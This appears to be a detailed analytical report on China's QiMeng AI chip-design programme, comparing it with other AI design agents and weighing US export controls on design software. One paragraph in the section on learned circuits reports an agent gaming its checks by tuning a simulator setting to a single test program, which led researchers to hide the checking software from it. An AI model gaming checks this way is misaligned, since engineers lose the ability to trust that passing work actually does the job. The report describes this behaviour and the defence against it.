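Another transformation copies the lists into the on-chip memory. A third replaces the loop with a single instruction, for which the tool finds an example in the chip's manual. Here the language model may write (in simplified form):

```
vector_add(out, a, b, 1024);
```

The structure is right but the length is wrong, perhaps because the model based it on the thread block size. Dong and colleagues show GPT-4 making this kind of mistake with the same two numbers.

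Xpiler runs a test after each transformation. In this case the first 1,024 results are correct and the other 1,285 are not. To find the fault, the tool prints intermediate values from the old and new programs and compares them, narrowing down the location by binary search. It then replaces the suspect number with an unknown, *L*, and asks the solver Z3 for a value that makes the instruction cover the same positions as the loop:

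(0 ≤ i < L) if and only if (0 ≤ i < 2309), for every whole number i

The only positive solution is *L* = 2309.

Finally, the tool looks for a faster version by trying different block sizes and using a tree search to choose the order of the transformations. A complete translation from CUDA to BANG C took between 1.2 and 7.8 hours for six typical operators. In the four translation directions that Dong and colleagues timed, the translated programs ran on average at 78% of the speed of hand-tuned libraries. The abstract gives only the best case, in which the translated program ran twice as fast as the library.

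### How often the translations work

Dong and colleagues tested 21 operators in eight sizes each, or 168 cases. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their tests.

| From | To CUDA | To BANG C | To HIP | To C for Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | – | 91.7 | 100 | 95.2 |
| BANG C | 95.8 | – | 97.0 | 95.2 |
| HIP | 100 | 86.9 | – | 96.4 |
| C for Intel | 98.2 | 88.7 | 99.4 | – |

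Xpiler's average score is about 95%. Its perfect scores are for translating between CUDA and HIP, which are so similar that OpenAI's o1 model got 98.2% in both directions when given a few examples. Translating into BANG C is the hardest, because its chip works differently and little BANG C code exists to train on. From CUDA to BANG C, o1 with examples scored 48.2%, Xpiler without its solver 54.2%, and the complete tool 91.7%. Without the solver, letting the language model debug its own code raised the score by less than one percentage point.

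The tool failed on deformable attention, an operator of about 200 lines with many nested loops and conditions. The model could not find suitable Cambricon instructions, and the solver could not turn the code into constraints.

This failure is also the source of the claim that Xpiler makes programmers up to 96 times as productive. A junior programmer needed about 30 days to write deformable attention for the Cambricon chip by hand. With Xpiler, the same job took 4.5 hours of computing and 3 hours of debugging. The factor of 96 comes from counting each of the 30 days as 24 hours. With 8-hour working days, it would be 32. For a senior programmer, who needed about 6 days by hand, it would be about 10 instead of the published 28.8. The version made with Xpiler also ran at only 69% of the speed of the senior programmer's own. The savings are still large, but they were measured on one operator with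 a handful of people.

### Why passing tests is weaker than proof

If the tests for the addition program had used only lists of up to 1,024 numbers, the faulty draft would have passed. A proof of equivalence would cover every input. No method can produce such a proof for all pairs of programs, but a proof is often possible for simple loops like the one above.

The solver gives proof-like assurance only for the pieces of code it fills in, and only if Xpiler has stated the constraints correctly. Code that passes its tests at the first attempt never reaches the solver. Complete translations don't have the "correctness guarantee" that Dong and colleagues describe, as success rates below 100% show. Those rates could be somewhat too high if the team counted successes with the same tests that guided the repairs.

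Operators for AI chips are especially hard to test. When thousands of threads run at once, two may write to the same place in memory, and the result can depend on which writes first, so a program might pass a hundred times and then fail. Rounding also makes results depend on the order of a calculation. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Fast operators usually change the order of additions, so the tests have to allow small differences and can miss a real error.

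Even a perfect score is weak evidence of how well a tool will translate new operators. The 168 cases are eight sizes of only 21 operators, and a tool that can translate one size can probably translate the others. With 21 independent successes, the failure rate on similar programs could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence, compared with less than 2% if all 168 cases were independent.

### Compilers and parallel code

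Errors are more serious in a compiler because they may carry over into every program it compiles. QiMeng has tried two ways of automating compiler work.

VEGA is a language model that writes a compiler's back end, the part that produces instructions for a particular processor. The researchers trained it on ComBack, a collection of compiler code. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of over 70%. VEGA also gives each part of the code a confidence score, so that engineers know where to look for mistakes. It assists compiler engineers, who still have to fix those mistakes before the back end will work.

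The other approach replaces the conventional compiler with a language model that translates C directly into a processor's instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy at this is below 50% for RISC-V. They trained their own neural compiler with extra examples based on compiler techniques, and it uses the grammar of the language as it translates. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on ExeBench, a collection of C functions with tests. The two figures may not be comparable, because the work they cite for the neural compiler translates C for x86 processors. An error rate of 1% is also very high for a compiler, since about ten functions would be wrong in a program with 1,000.

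Newer projects try to improve how the model uses feedback. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues describe QiMeng-NeuComBack, which provides a benchmark for neural compilers and a method in which a model reviews how it fixed earlier mistakes and uses what it learns to rewrite its instructions to itself.

QiMeng-MuPa turns ordinary sequential programs into parallel ones using two models that train each other. A translator writes the parallel version, and a tester writes checks for it. As the tester improves, it can catch subtler mistakes, which gives the translator better examples to learn from. Better tests can make undetected errors rarer but can't rule them out, although the website describes the method as ensuring that the original and parallel programs do the same thing.

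## How other automated chip-design systems compare

The design of QiMeng-CPU-v1 was sent for manufacture in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Most later projects instead use a language model to write hardware code, as an engineer would, and standard design software to check the code and turn it into a circuit. Several of these projects claim a "first" of their own, so whether QiMeng was first depends on which steps of the work one counts.

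### Early work

In 2023, researchers at New York University designed an 8-bit processor by conversing with GPT-4. In this project, called Chip-Chat, the model translated the engineers' plain-language requests into Verilog, according to NYU Tandon's *Chips for the Rest of Us*. The university had the chip manufactured and, in *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”*, calls it the world's first microchip designed through conversations with a language model. That doesn't conflict with QiMeng's claim, because QiMeng-CPU-v1 was designed without a language model.

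Google's AlphaChip positions the large blocks of a chip. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* credits it with cutting this step from months to hours, but Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, the new company of AlphaChip's creators. Other researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip beats conventional placement software, and Google has replied that those researchers skipped the advance training its method requires.

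Larger processors followed. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) write in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* that the developers of ChatCPU, a language-model platform, reported the tape-out of a RISC-V CPU in 2024. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a group of agents that write hardware code, check it and use OpenLane 2, a free program, to produce chip layouts. By the time the press called QiMeng the first system of its kind, others had already used language models to design working or nearly finished chips, though with more help from people.

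### From 219 words to a layout

The system that comes closest to "fully automated" appeared in March 2026. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word list of requirements, and within 12 hours it produced several versions of a 32-bit RISC-V core, with layouts. All three work at Verkor, which develops the agent.

The requirements specified a pipeline of five stages, an average of at most 1.5 clock ticks per instruction and a target clock of 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a public RISC-V simulator. It worked as follows:

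1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by following sample instructions through the pipeline, tick by tick.
2. It wrote the Verilog for each module, along with a test bench, and corrected the module until it passed.
3. It ran test programs on the whole core and compared every change to the registers and memory with Spike's.
4. It produced a layout, read the timing reports and rewrote the code wherever signals arrived too late.

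In step 3, for example, the third value written to a register was wrong. The program had jumped to a new address, but the core still carried out the instruction after the jump, which it had already fetched. The agent traced the error to the logic that should have discarded that instruction. In step 4, the agent completed layouts for designs with different delays after a jump, then chose the fastest.

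The best version runs at 1.48 GHz and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues ran on QiMeng-CPU-v2 without publishing a score. Krishna and colleagues compare it with an Intel Celeron laptop processor that ran at 1.2 GHz. These results come from design software, and for several reasons they look better than a real chip's would. The layout is for ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. The core has no caches of its own, and the requirements let the agent assume that data from caches arrive within the same clock tick. The score therefore leaves out the time spent waiting for memory that probably slowed QiMeng-CPU-v1 so much.

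The paper's title also calls the processor "Linux-capable". But the requirements don't include the atomic instructions that Linux needs, and Krishna and colleagues don't report starting Linux on it. The physical QiMeng-CPU-v1 chip did start Linux.

The specification is short but reflects some expertise, such as the limit on ticks per instruction, without which the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software, and once tried to speed up the circuit by reducing the number of dependent lines of code. The timing reports exposed such mistakes, but Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will still be needed.

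Some people in the industry objected that the language models behind the agent had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores during training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this objection specious, but the new version's main test partly addresses it. The agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a recent Google method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory as it generates text. The team knew of no existing TurboQuant hardware that the agent could have copied, although the agent did have a software version to work from.

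The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units and meets its 125 MHz target when laid out for an FPGA. The agent tested the complete system only in simulation, with data from a small language model and a context of just 64 tokens. It found and fixed one circuit that calculated exponentials too inaccurately. Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck.

### Agents that improve existing processors

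Other groups start with a processor that already works. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework built at the University of California, Berkeley, for connecting language models to chip-design tools. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 added three groups of RISC-V instructions to BOOM, a large, human-designed open-source processor.

Each version had to pass short tests of the new instructions, then the standard tests of the old ones, and finally long random mixtures of both. The framework compared the results with Spike's and sent any failure back to the model. Using the model cost between $5 and $46 per group, while the checks for the two larger groups ran on a cluster with 1,024 processor cores.

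To test the processor with the new bit-manipulation instructions, the researchers ran the SPEC 2006 suite on FPGAs, executing about 25.5 trillion instructions. That is about 25 times the minimum that Cheng and colleagues report for QiMeng-CPU-v2. It is also close to the 30 trillion independent tests needed to confirm the first QiMeng CPU's target error rate, although real programs repeat many instructions. The new instructions made the suite 5.6% faster on average, but most of the gain came from one program, which ran 66% faster. Without it, the average gain would have been about 1.4%.

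In another experiment, an agent rewrote the processor's slowest chains of logic. This doubled the clock speed in an older 130-nanometre process, from about 47 to 95 MHz, for $202 in model fees. Cui and colleagues also tested each version in a commercial 16-nanometre process hidden from the agent, and only the first change helped there. An agent can tune a design too closely to the process it gets feedback from, which may also be true of Design Conductor's result in ASAP7.

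At the University of Tokyo, Itoh and Kadomoto used AI agents to turn a simple single-cycle RISC-V core into one that can start up to three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order. A human supervisor set the goals, suggested these techniques and approved the work. The records for three late improvements contain 11 messages from the supervisor and 29 versions of the code.

The finished core runs on an FPGA board at 130 MHz and scores 5.61 CoreMark per MHz, 12% more than the published score of NaxRiscv, an open-source core. But it uses more than twice as many FPGA logic units as NaxRiscv, and the two tests had different settings. Design Conductor's core scores about 2.2 on the same measure, less than the 2.87 that the Tokyo core scored when it was still a plain five-stage design.

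The experiment also shows why long tests matter. One change made the core faster over 10 rounds of CoreMark but 10% slower over 8,000. At round 238, the predictor that controls when the core delays reading from memory got stuck predicting a delay, and the delays prevented the errors that would have corrected it. The core still gave correct answers throughout, so testing only for correctness would not have revealed the problem. The FPGA board revealed the slowdown more than three hours before a simulator confirmed it. For the finished core, 8,000 rounds took 25 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to fit the design to the board, and almost four hours in a simulator.

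The strongest evidence from industry concerns small parts of large chips. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes the chip as AI-assisted and reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, reports that a model redesigned one multiplier to use about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two, and that OpenAI confirmed the improvement in manufactured silicon.

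OpenAI's models also rewrote circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had refined for years. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area, but does not break the figure down. AMD included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent to the factory. Because AMD has a strong reason to check changes to its own product, this is better outside evidence than QiMeng has for either CPU. However, it is evidence that the models can improve parts of a chip, not that they can design a whole one.

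OpenAI also tested whether its models could design a small 32-bit RISC-V core from a written specification, the task closest to QiMeng-CPU-v1. Across 9,881 scored runs, the models generally did better when they started from the specification than when they modified an existing core. 郑 points out that the test allowed designs up to 16 times the original core's area and used clock speeds estimated before the wires were routed. The specification could also leave out some of the original's features.

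### What "Level 5" means

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* described ChipStack, a new agent from the design-software maker Cadence, as an assistant to engineers. Cadence called it the "world's first agentic workflow" for automating chip design and verification, although ASIC-Agent had appeared six months earlier.

By the end of May, Cadence had promoted ChipStack to "Level 5", the top of the company's own five-level scale. *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026), published by Cadence, defines this level as an agent taking a design from specification through verification "with minimal human intervention". Engineers can still step in, review important decisions and give final approval, whereas a level 5 self-driving car never needs a person to take the wheel. ChipStack does roughly the same front-end work that QiMeng's developers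 call fully automated, with the important addition of a plan for verification. A separate Cadence product handles the layout.

The scale also differs from the three levels that Chang and colleagues use for the LPCM, so a "level" means little unless the reader knows which company or research group defined it.

Cadence claims, based on work with NVIDIA, that ChipStack makes verification more than 40 times as fast, cutting the time from five weeks to less than a day. The figure compares elapsed time, not hours of human labour. Cadence planned to give its first customers access in the second half of 2026. In March, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, still described full automation as a dream. In *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, he imagines asking a model for a new graphics processor and going skiing for a couple of days while it works.

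Architect Labs, a start-up, says its AI-designed Redwood chip has 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano and uses about 47% less power. But Redwood exists only as a design on an FPGA, and the company calculated how it would perform if manufactured (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). The comparison between QiMeng-CPU-v2 and the Cortex-A53 has the same weakness.

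### Layout is still hard

QiMeng leaves layout to conventional tools, and tests by the Chinese start-up NovaSilicon suggest that much work remains in layout. 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026) reports two tests comparing the company's agents with general ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

One test used an industrial design with 99 large blocks of fixed shape, which an agent had to place in an L-shaped area. NovaSilicon's agent scored 58 out of 100 on average and GPT-6 Astra 31, while an earlier layout by human engineers scored 92. The agent's lead over GPT-6 Astra, the headline result, is smaller than its gap to the engineers. NovaSilicon devised the scoring and used only one design, so the exact scores warrant caution.

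The other comparison covered 40 analogue circuits, whose layouts engineers normally draw by hand. NovaSilicon's agent produced acceptable layouts for 72.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra for 70.8%, a difference of less than one circuit. For one oscillator, GPT-6 Astra's layouts passed every electrical check but were about 209 micrometres long and less than 10 wide, which makes them hard to fit into a chip. The tests did not check for this, but a layout engineer would know to avoid it.

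### The systems side by side

The table lists the main systems with the strongest evidence for each. Vendors' figures are their own.

| System | Input | Steps covered | Human help | Largest design | Physical proof | Speed measure | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QiMeng-CPU-v1 | Correct outputs, test programs | Logic of the core | Choice of registers, other blocks, layout | 32-bit CPU core | Manufactured chip | 9.2 DMIPS | Its makers |
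| QiMeng-CPU-v2 | Correct outputs, example programs | Logic of the core | Overall arrangement of the core | 32-bit superscalar core | FPGA | 3,580 DMIPS, simulated | Its makers |
| Chip-Chat | Conversation | Hardware code | Engineers guided the model | 8-bit processor | Manufactured chip | None | Its makers |
| Design Conductor | 219 words, manuals, simulator | Specification to layout | Requirements | 32-bit five-stage core | None | CoreMark 3,261, simulated | Its makers |
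| Design Conductor 2.0 | Short request, research paper, software | Architecture to FPGA layout | Request, review | Accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units | None; simulation only | 125 MHz, from timing software | Its makers |
| CHIA | Existing core, specification, simulator | Changes to hardware code, synthesis | Setting up the checks | Additions to the BOOM core | FPGA | 5.6% faster on SPEC 2006 | Its makers |
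| Tokyo core | Simple existing core | Hardware code to FPGA | Goals, techniques, approval | Three-wide out-of-order core | FPGA | 5.61 CoreMark per MHz | Its makers |
| OpenAI's models | Existing circuits | Changes to hardware code | Engineers at OpenAI and AMD | Blocks within large chips | Multiplier in silicon | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | OpenAI; AMD adopted some changes |
| NovaSilicon's layout agent | Finished logic | Placement of large blocks | Company engineers use the tool | 99 large blocks | None | 58 out of 100; people scored 92 | Its makers |
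| ChipStack | Specification | Hardware code and verification | Guidance, final approval | Not stated | Not stated | Verification 40 times as fast | Cadence, with NVIDIA |

QiMeng has a good claim to be the first automated system to produce the logic of a manufactured CPU core, since none of the others had done so by 2021. The broader description "first fully automated chip design" is harder to justify, because people and conventional tools produced the layout of QiMeng-CPU-v1. Design Conductor automated more of the process, from a written specification to a layout, but did not produce a chip.

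One project came close to automating the whole design process, though a person was in charge throughout. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, using consumer products to direct a group of AI agents, took a design from application to tape-out in five weeks. The design has formal proofs at each layer, and the paper states exactly how much each proof covers.

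### Learned circuits and written code

QiMeng's BSD method and the newer agents both produce Verilog files, but very different ones. Design Conductor's file has separate modules for fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, with names an engineer would recognise. QiMeng-CPU-v1's file encodes a diagram with about a million nodes, each of which tests one bit. The QiMeng team had to analyse the diagram afterwards to identify broad regions, such as the instruction decoder.

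Both approaches usually need a simulator. BSD derives the design from the simulator, while the agents design from a specification and what the language model learned in training, then use the simulator to check the result. An agent can therefore start work on a new idea before anyone has written a complete simulator. The Tokyo project used a custom Python simulator for its checks.

The two also differ in how easily people can change the result. To add an instruction to a learned circuit, a team could extend the simulator and rerun the program, which took five hours for the first CPU. But the new diagram might differ from the old one throughout, so the team would have to repeat the tests and layout. In the CHIA experiments, the model added instructions to the existing code, and engineers could read exactly what it had changed.

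BSD repairs errors automatically by splitting the leaf that gave the wrong output, but this corrects only the inputs that reach that leaf. Design Conductor's error with jumps had a single cause, and one correction to the code fixed it for every program. However, finding that cause required interpretation, which a language model can get wrong.

Agents also make timing mistakes that BSD avoids. BSD keeps the registers fixed, so a test can check one clock cycle at a time. An agent may move or remove registers to make a circuit faster, and then the timing has to be checked too. In 郑's example, one module passes results to another. If the agent removes a register and the second module pauses, a result that used to wait in that register may be lost or overwritten. To rule this out, engineers have to compare the old and new circuits over whole sequences of inputs, including pauses and resets.

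An agent may also satisfy the checks without doing the job. In one CHIA experiment, the agent had to make a simulator match the timing of the BOOM processor. It added a setting tuned to a single test program, and the match became much worse on one of the hidden programs. Cui and colleagues therefore keep the checking software where the model can't see or change it. BSD can also fit its examples too closely, as with the rare case of two equal numbers, but it can't alter its tests.

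BSD is best suited to a processor with an unusual instruction set, a reliable simulator and no existing hardware code. The method needs no examples of good Verilog and doesn't rely on a language model trained on open-source cores. It also doesn't have to interpret a written specification, which could introduce errors. But the team has not yet tested it on such a processor.

The arguments for written code are speed and people's ability to check it. Agents can rearrange a whole processor after reading a timing report, whereas QiMeng's team had to choose QiMeng-CPU-v2's arrangement themselves. The Tokyo core completes 1.6 instructions per clock cycle in a simulation of CoreMark. Cheng and colleagues' preprint implies about 0.43 for QiMeng-CPU-v2, unless it gave the inverse by mistake. The comparison is rough because the programs may have differed and the Tokyo core keeps all its data in fast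 memory on the FPGA. A CoreMark score for QiMeng-CPU-v2 would allow a fairer comparison.

QiMeng's planned Hardware Design Agent would use a language model to write the code and BSD to repair it, a combination that none of the other systems described here uses. This could catch errors that a language model cannot fix by itself, but the plan converts the code into a BSD before repairing it. Unless the team can carry the repairs back into the original code, engineers would have no readable version of the repaired design when they most need to see what changed.

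## Signs of use, and dependence on foreign design software

Chinese chipmakers get most of their design software from three foreign companies. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to Germany's Siemens. Together they took 82% of the revenue in China's market in 2024, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by the *South China Morning Post* and reposted by SemiWiki. The US government restricted all three companies' sales to China shortly before QiMeng appeared in June 2025, and many reports presented QiMeng as an answer to the restrictions. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World’s First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025), for example, described it as a possible sign of less reliance on Synopsys and Cadence.

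### The restrictions and their relaxation

On 23 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply design software to China. Cadence writes in its annual report that the requirement applied if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. Siemens said the industry had received the news the same day. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to press reports quoted in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received its letter from BIS on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year.

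The restrictions lasted 40 days. On 2 July, Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had rescinded them with immediate effect and that the company was restoring its Chinese customers' access. Cadence did the same, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) cites a Reuters report that BIS also lifted the requirements for Siemens. Cadence usually licenses its software for two or three years at a time, with updates included. Many customers therefore probably missed updates, support and renewals but did not lose programs they had already installed.

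The QiMeng preprint came out 13 days after the first letter, too soon to be a response to it. By then the first CPU was more than three years old.

Even after the relaxation, American companies need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Cambricon, the AI chip company with close links to the QiMeng team, has been on the list since December 2022, so the July letters did not restore its access. On 28 July 2025, BIS (2025) fined Cadence $95 million for illegally exporting design tools and technology to listed Chinese organisations with ties to military supercomputers.

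A rule that took effect on 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, most Chinese chip designers can therefore buy American design software, but those the rule covers could lose access within weeks if BIS lets the suspension end.

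Synopsys wants to sell more in China. On 30 September 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, a model for automating chip design. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia interview, reports that the company is exploring work with Chinese AI laboratories on similar tools for the Chinese market. If it succeeds, Chinese designers could get automated design tools from a foreign supplier that QiMeng was supposed to help them replace.

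### Which part of the work QiMeng replaces

QiMeng's CPU program automates the writing of Verilog code, the part of chip design that the May 2025 restrictions on American software affected least. A Chinese company that lost access to that software while designing a small RISC-V controller could still have written the Verilog, which is an open standard and needs only a text editor. It would have needed other software to turn the code into gates, lay out the chip and run the final checks.

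Lu reported in 2023 that the researchers wanted to replace the hand-written code that design tools take as input. The next step still uses tools such as Synopsys's Design Compiler.

The BSD method may make a design team more dependent on such software. The first CPU's area suggests that commercial software removed about 95% of the design's gates. An engineer's Verilog is usually much closer to its final size from the start, so a company that had to switch to a weaker synthesis program would lose more on a BSD design than on a hand-written one.

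Testing also relies on foreign products. The team tested the second CPU on an FPGA board from Xilinx, which belongs to the American company AMD.

### What Chinese tools could do by late 2026

The strongest sign of a domestic alternative to foreign design software is a tool chain that Huawei made by connecting programs from several Chinese developers and tried on a real chip project. A speaker described the work at a forum in Beijing on 24 November 2026. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) names two of the programs, both from the Hangzhou company Phlexing.

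One of them, GloryEX, extracts the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wiring. In the 32-bit adder, the wires that pass carries from one column to the next slow the signal. Once engineers know each wire's resistance and capacitance, they can calculate whether the last carry will arrive before the clock ticks. The other program, GloryBolt, checks whether the chip's power supply will work reliably. A design has to pass both the timing and power checks before it goes to a factory, and QiMeng has no tool for either.

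Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called the project the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. Phlexing is a supplier and was describing its own work at its customer's event. TechNode's short report does not identify the chip or its manufacturing process, which matters because a tool chain that can handle a 28-nanometre controller may be inadequate for a leading AI chip.

Cadence's annual report lists six "emerging players in China" among its competitors, including Empyrean, X-EPIC and Giga Design Automation. Their inclusion suggests they have some commercial weight, though companies tend to list competitors generously when describing risks to investors.

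According to 机器之心, customers of the start-up NovaSilicon supply a specification, and the company's own engineers use its agents to produce the layout. NovaSilicon compares its package of agents and design experience to the kit of process data that a factory gives chip designers. Customers would not need a large design team. But the agents still use circuit simulators, so the service changes who does the work more than it removes the need for design software.

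The table brings these tools together with the work that QiMeng covers.

| Step | QiMeng's part | Chinese alternative to foreign software |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the logic | BSD for whole cores, CodeV models for small modules | None needed |
| Checking the logic | Random tests, and a solver for the second CPU's predictor | Possibly in Huawei's chain, but not named |
| Turning code into gates | None | Possibly in Huawei's chain, but not named |
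| Placing large blocks | None | NovaSilicon's agent, with weaker results than engineers |
| Placing gates and routing wires | None | Possibly in Huawei's chain, but not named |
| Extracting resistance and capacitance | None | Phlexing's GloryEX |
| Checking the power supply | None | Phlexing's GloryBolt |

Free software is another option for simple chips. OpenLane 2, which the developers of ASIC-Agent used to produce layouts, does not require a licence from Synopsys or Cadence. It might well be able to lay out a core as small as QiMeng-CPU-v1 in an older manufacturing process, but the QiMeng team has not published such a test.

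Public money may also speed up development of the Chinese tools. In August 2026, the city of Beijing introduced what its officials call China's first dedicated "AI4Chip" policy. It covers chip design, manufacturing, packaging, testing, equipment and materials, according to *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (Li, 2026). QiMeng's researchers work in Beijing on this kind of project, so they could plausibly benefit. For now, the policy is evidence of what officials want, but not much evidence of which tools work.

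### How QiMeng could help anyway

A design method can help China's chip industry without replacing any foreign software, most directly by saving time. The team estimates that writing hardware code takes more than 70% of a 12-to-18-month project, so a program that wrote all the code almost instantly would leave about four to five months of work. This is the best case, because a bulky or slow circuit could easily make the later steps take longer than they do now.

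Shorter projects would matter most for specialised chips, because their design costs are spread over fewer sales. TrendForce, citing Tech Wire Asia, expects QiMeng to be used first for such chips. It also warns that a commercial chip must give the right answers, be possible to manufacture with few defects, stay cool enough and keep working for years or even decades, and that current AI systems struggle to handle all these demands at once.

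China's chip factories lag behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so another argument is that better design could get more out of the transistors they can make. The World Internet Conference writes that QiMeng could surpass manual design and "achieve better performance under identical fabrication technology". This would reduce the effect of export controls, but QiMeng's hardware so far is evidence against the claim. The first CPU did far less work per clock cycle than a 486, and its learning program had no target for speed. The graphics accelerator that Chang and colleagues designed supports the argument better, but it hasn't been built.

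QiMeng's software tools have the strongest case for practical use, because companies that can't get NVIDIA's chips have to move their programs to Chinese chips, and QiMeng-Xpiler does part of that job for Cambricon's. Moving programs this way requires no chip-design software.

Demand for such tools may be growing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies that rent NVIDIA chips abroad may therefore have to run more of their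 programs at home.

Some of QiMeng's software tools also depended on foreign language models. Xpiler, AutoOS and the first CodeV models all relied on OpenAI's GPT models. For CodeV-R1, the team used Chinese models instead, starting from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and replacing GPT with DeepSeek's models. The change was easy because replacing a language model takes little more than new prompts and tests, whereas a new synthesis or layout program has to work with a particular factory's process.

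Woz Ahmed, the former Imagination Technologies executive, told Lu in 2023 that AI was China's "best hope" for developing its own design software, if it could get enough relevant training data. The shortage of such data is also one of the main obstacles to the LPCM. Foreign companies have an advantage here because they have spent decades working with chip designers, and Synopsys is now combining that experience with OpenAI's models.

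### Downloads, outside tests and recognition

Zhang and colleagues call QiMeng "an open-source project" on its website, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that the developers had put it on GitHub. An open-source release's usefulness to outsiders depends on what it contains. The most useful part is the weights (the numbers that training produces) for a language model, and the Verilog file, or else the learning program and its examples, for a CPU. A company also needs permission to reuse published code before it can safely build a product on it. The website's overview gives no single licence for the whole programme, so a company would have to check each component separately.

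The CodeV models show the clearest signs of outside interest. According to the World Internet Conference, users had downloaded them more than 32,000 times by November 2025, and researchers at NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, Amazon and Huawei had cited them. Downloads do not measure how many people use a model, since one laboratory may download it many times and others may try it once and delete it. Citations are also weak evidence of use, because a researcher may cite a model only to report that a newer one beats it.

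At least two outside groups have run the models. Liu and colleagues tested CodeV-R1 at NVIDIA and nearly matched the published score, which amounts to an independent reproduction of one result. GRADE-RTL turned circuits written by CodeV into chip layouts. Both groups were studying the models rather than using them to design a product.

No outside reproduction of either CPU is known, though one would not have to be expensive. A university laboratory with the Verilog file for a core could load it onto an FPGA board and count the clock cycles in a Dhrystone run, without repeating the search that produced the design. For QiMeng-CPU-v2, this would show whether the CPI of 2.3 in the preprint was a mistake.

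No commercial product that uses a QiMeng component has come to light either. Cambricon would be a natural first user of QiMeng-Xpiler because of its ties to the team, but those ties are not evidence that it has adopted the tool. Companies often keep their internal tools private, so some use may have gone unreported. But OpenAI could cite AMD, which put some of the changes made by OpenAI's models into a real chip design, and the QiMeng team has not named a comparable customer.

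The World Internet Conference has recognised QiMeng in a profile that presents the developers' results, including claims to several world firsts, and lists the leading conferences and journals that have accepted their papers. It also quotes *Nature*'s news service, which described the first CPU as "good news for Chinese chip development". The profile names no prize and reports no measurements by the World Internet Conference's own experts. Acceptance of a paper by a leading conference is stronger evidence because reviewers examine the methods, but they do not usually rebuild a processor to check its speed.

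### The plan to reach 3 nanometres

In June 2025, TrendForce reported that the team planned to take QiMeng to advanced manufacturing processes "like 3nm" and to work more closely with chip factories. TrendForce credits this to EE Times China, a trade publication, and cites no paper or named researcher. The team's papers describe a 65-nanometre chip and a 28-nanometre tape-out. The project's website lists no 3-nanometre design, and no later report of progress towards one is known.

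It is also unclear what the plan would involve. The BSD program outputs Verilog, which does not depend on the manufacturing process, so in principle a company could send the same file to a 3-nanometre factory. The later steps would be the difficult ones, and QiMeng has no tools for them. Designers would need the factory's confidential process data and layout software that works with it. They would also have to account for wire delays, which matter more as transistors shrink and which BSD ignores when choosing a circuit.

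Finding a factory has become harder since 2025. Under US rules, an advanced processor that a foreign factory makes for a designer that lacks US approval is presumed to be a data-centre AI chip, which needs an export licence. The factory can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the chip is too small, but the November 2026 rule gives designers headquartered in China fewer ways to qualify. A small general-purpose CPU like QiMeng's is nothing like a data-centre chip, but its designers might still have to convince a foreign factory, and possibly BIS, of that before it could be made at 3 nanometres.
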